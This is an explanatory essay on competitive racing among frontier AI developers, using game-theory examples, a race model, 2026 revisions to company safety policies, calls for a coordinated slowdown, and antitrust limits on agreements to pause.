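All four premises hold fairly well for an ordinary large firm, such as a bank that buys its models from a developer. But the bank's programme leaves extreme risk roughly where it was mainly because the bank had little influence over it to begin with, since it doesn't decide whether anyone trains or releases a frontier model. The bank could gain some influence by refusing to buy from developers that don't let outsiders test their models, but the programme's job would have to include this.

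A frontier developer with a safety framework can partly answer three of the premises. Its legal form may let directors put safety ahead of profit, some of its tests are designed to detect extreme dangers, and somebody can usually stop a release. But the premise about who bears the loss still holds almost entirely. Harrow would bear only 1.5% of the loss in its example, and a framework doesn't change that share. Tests and the power to stop a release reduce the risk only if the people who use them give weight to the 98.5% that would fall on others.

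## Can one company hold back while its rivals go on?

Suppose a frontier developer's leaders gave full weight to harm to strangers and held back any model whose test results looked bad. The total danger might still hardly change, because other companies can train and sell a similar model.

How much one company's restraint achieves depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has three rivals, and each of the four has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of a model during its own research. If Harrow stops that research, the total chance falls from about 0.4% to 0.3%. But if the worry is that someone will use a model to make a pathogen, and any of the four companies' models would do, Harrow achieves almost nothing by holding back its own model once its rivals' models are on sale.

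Harrow could also lose the money that pays for its safety work. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Such a company could keep selling its older models during a long pause, but only until a rival offered something better. Researchers who want to work on the best models might leave Harrow, and legislators might stop asking for its advice. If the lost business let a careless rival train larger models, and the rival's risk doubled to 0.2%, the total risk would return to about 0.4%.

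### Two companies and six weeks

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Suppose Harrow and a rival called Calder have each finished a model, and each can launch now or wait six weeks for more tests. If only one launches now, it takes $400 million of business from the other. Each early launch also risks an accident that would set back the whole industry, at an expected cost of $300 million to each company. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both waiting.

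| | Calder waits | Calder launches |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow waits | Harrow 0, Calder 0 | Harrow −700, Calder +100 |
| Harrow launches | Harrow +100, Calder −700 | Harrow −600, Calder −600 |

If Calder waits, Harrow gains $100 million by launching. If Calder launches, Harrow loses $700 million by waiting but only $600 million by launching. So Harrow should launch whatever Calder does, and the same goes for Calder. Both launch, and each ends up $600 million worse off than if both had waited. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be much larger.

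A large enough penalty would make both companies wait. In this game, launching is worth $400 million in business to a company and costs it $300 million in accident risk. A legal fine of $200 million for launching before the tests were done would raise the cost to $500 million, more than the launch is worth. Both would also wait if they expected the backlash from an accident to be so severe that each untested launch cost every company $450 million. Anthropic has told investors that an incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business, as Boston 25 News reported, so it already expects to share some of that cost.

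Trust alone can't help in the original game, because Harrow does better by launching even if it is certain that Calder will wait. Trust matters when a company gains less by launching alone. Suppose half the business that a company loses by waiting goes to neither of them. A company that launches alone then gains $200 million in business, which is less than its accident cost. Harrow should now do whatever it expects Calder to do, and with these numbers it should wait if it thinks Calder is more than 50% likely to wait.

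Companies also face each other repeatedly. If Calder would respond to an early launch by never waiting again, Harrow would gain $100 million once and then lose $600 million in every later round. So even in the original game, Harrow should keep waiting as long as each round has at least a one in seven chance of leading to another. But this works only if each company can see what the other did, and it fails if either expects the next model to decide who wins the race, as a developer close to automating its own research might well do.

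*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation, all of which appear in this game. High trust means Harrow is confident that Calder will wait. Shared upside means both gain if both wait, and shared downside means both lose if both launch. Low exposure means a company loses little by waiting alone, and low advantage means it gains little by launching alone.

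Anthropic looks highly exposed to losing customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The advantage of launching first may be smaller than executives think, since, according to Yeni Şafak, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as that companies' interests conflict more than they do. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it won't help a company that correctly expects its rival to launch.

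### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses a caution level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. A winner with a caution level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

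The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team's caution is *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest possible skill. When *μ* is larger, skill matters more and recklessness matters less. The table sets *μ* at 1.

| Number of teams | Value of a rival's safe victory | What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
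|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Nobody's skill | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | Nobody's skill | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nobody's skill | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | Everyone's skill | 67% |

A leader that can see the runner-up's skill is only as cautious as its lead allows. If its skill is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, its caution can be at most 0.3. If their skills are equal, it can't be cautious at all. This explains the last row, which may seem surprising because information usually helps people make better decisions.

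The model leaves out that real developers sell competing products for years rather than winning a single prize, that some safety work also improves the product, and that governments can intervene. Its percentages are therefore not predictions, but the direction of the effects is plausible. The model also suggests that developers should be careful about what they tell one another. News of a rival's skill can make a race more dangerous, while proof that the rival is being careful could create the trust needed in the two-company game.

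### How rivals entered the safety rules

Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes both the policy passage and Kaplan's remark.

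Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional promises. It would still delay a dangerous model, but only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If competitors had strong protections, it planned to make its own at least as strong.

Defenders of the change say that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics answer that the old text specified when Anthropic would pause, and that a company that meant to pause only if others did too should have said so in the promise. The critics seem right about how most people would have read it. But Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit, because a company that waits alone loses in the two-company game.

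OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in the autumn of 2026, so the clause may change.

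Each clause makes sense for a company on its own, but the two work badly together. If Anthropic waits only when it is clearly ahead, it has no duty to wait when the leaders are level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the other developer, but it could keep that promise while dropping to just above that developer's level. Each company also judges for itself whether it has a lead or whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and has a commercial reason to choose the answer that lets it launch.

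### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They wanted a global agreement and a way to check that competitors kept to it, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima.

Employees of several developers made a similar request on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A request like this one, to make a slowdown possible, is much easier to sign than a request to slow down now.

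More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he wrote, "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic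 would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but other companies, and eventually other countries, would have to join in limiting the rate of progress.

Altman agreed, having said after the Hugging Face breach that developers might have to pace their work. Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but most of the danger from internal deployment would remain. Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together.

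Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, he and six companies signed a White House accord that covers controls and audits but does not set a pace for AI development. Alberto also reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance. This makes coordination harder, because an American company may believe that its American rivals will wait but still fear a Chinese one.

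Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected that developers could soon train models able to fully automate AI research. That explanation is reasonable, but narrower than Amodei's statement that companies must slow the improvement of their models.

It is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic tells investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the company's listing documents as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Yeni Şafak reports that the company warned investors its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer precautions.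 NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that the rest of the industry may not take similar measures, leaving risks that Anthropic can't fully reduce by itself.

Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next training run in November without waiting for an agreement. So it was willing to slow down alone for a few weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei would like.

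### Is holding back alone useless?

A short delay can be valuable if other people use the time. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said many other companies might have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If defenders fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they would remove almost half of the flaws in six months, and rival models would do less damage when they arrived.

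A company can also set a norm that rivals follow. In September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to trusted testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos five months earlier. OpenAI's own rules gave it reasons to do this, so we can't tell how much Anthropic's example mattered. The evidence that one company influenced another is stronger for embedded evaluators, because Altman explicitly promised to match Amodei's pledge. But accepting evaluators burdens a developer far less than a long delay, and rivals copy precautions more readily when the burden is small.

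A developer that tries a safeguard and publishes the resources it required makes it harder for others to call the safeguard impractical. Rivals and legislators can cite OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra computing for its monitoring, even if the overhead would differ at other companies.

Voluntary steps can also become law. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and California now requires large developers to have such a policy and follow it. But California did not take the much bigger step of requiring them to hold back models they judge too dangerous.

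So restraint by one company has some use, although the benefits don't last long. It is most useful when the company is months ahead, when the danger comes from its own research, or when it can show others a safeguard worth copying. It does least to prevent misuse when an equally capable model is already on sale. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier, which is that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. Researchers learn things from powerful models that they can't learn from weak ones, but the argument would justify almost any training run unless the company also decided in advance what would make it stop.

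### Can competitors legally agree to wait?

Harrow and Calder could solve their problem by agreeing to wait six weeks, but that agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

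Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. A promise among rivals to launch nothing until March looks a lot like a limit on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that companies cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and the case for a pause comes close to that argument.

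Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. In a comment on an inquiry that American antitrust agencies opened in February 2026, the Mercatus Center argued that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, Harrow and Calder could probably share a set of biology tests, but would have more trouble defending a joint launch date. They are also allowed to lobby together for a law that makes everyone wait. Each company is free to decide independently to wait and to announce its decision, but if the two exchanged private assurances first, a court could treat their separate announcements as an agreement.

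An article in Lawfare proposes that antitrust agencies promise in published guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress create safe harbours for responsible coordination. Guidance would reassure company lawyers, whose caution can prevent talks that a court would have allowed. But it wouldn't fully protect the companies, because customers and state governments can also bring antitrust cases.

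Critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden new companies with rules that only rich ones could afford to follow.

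This objection is strong against a broad exemption, which could let the leaders divide up the market in the name of safety. It is weaker against a delay that applies only to the most capable models, because smaller companies could use the time to catch up. An exemption could also be limited to test results and launch delays, exclude discussion of prices or customers, and expire unless Congress renewed it.

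The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to set the pace. If a law required Harrow and Calder to finish the same tests before launching, they wouldn't need an agreement or mutual trust, and neither would lose customers to the other by waiting.
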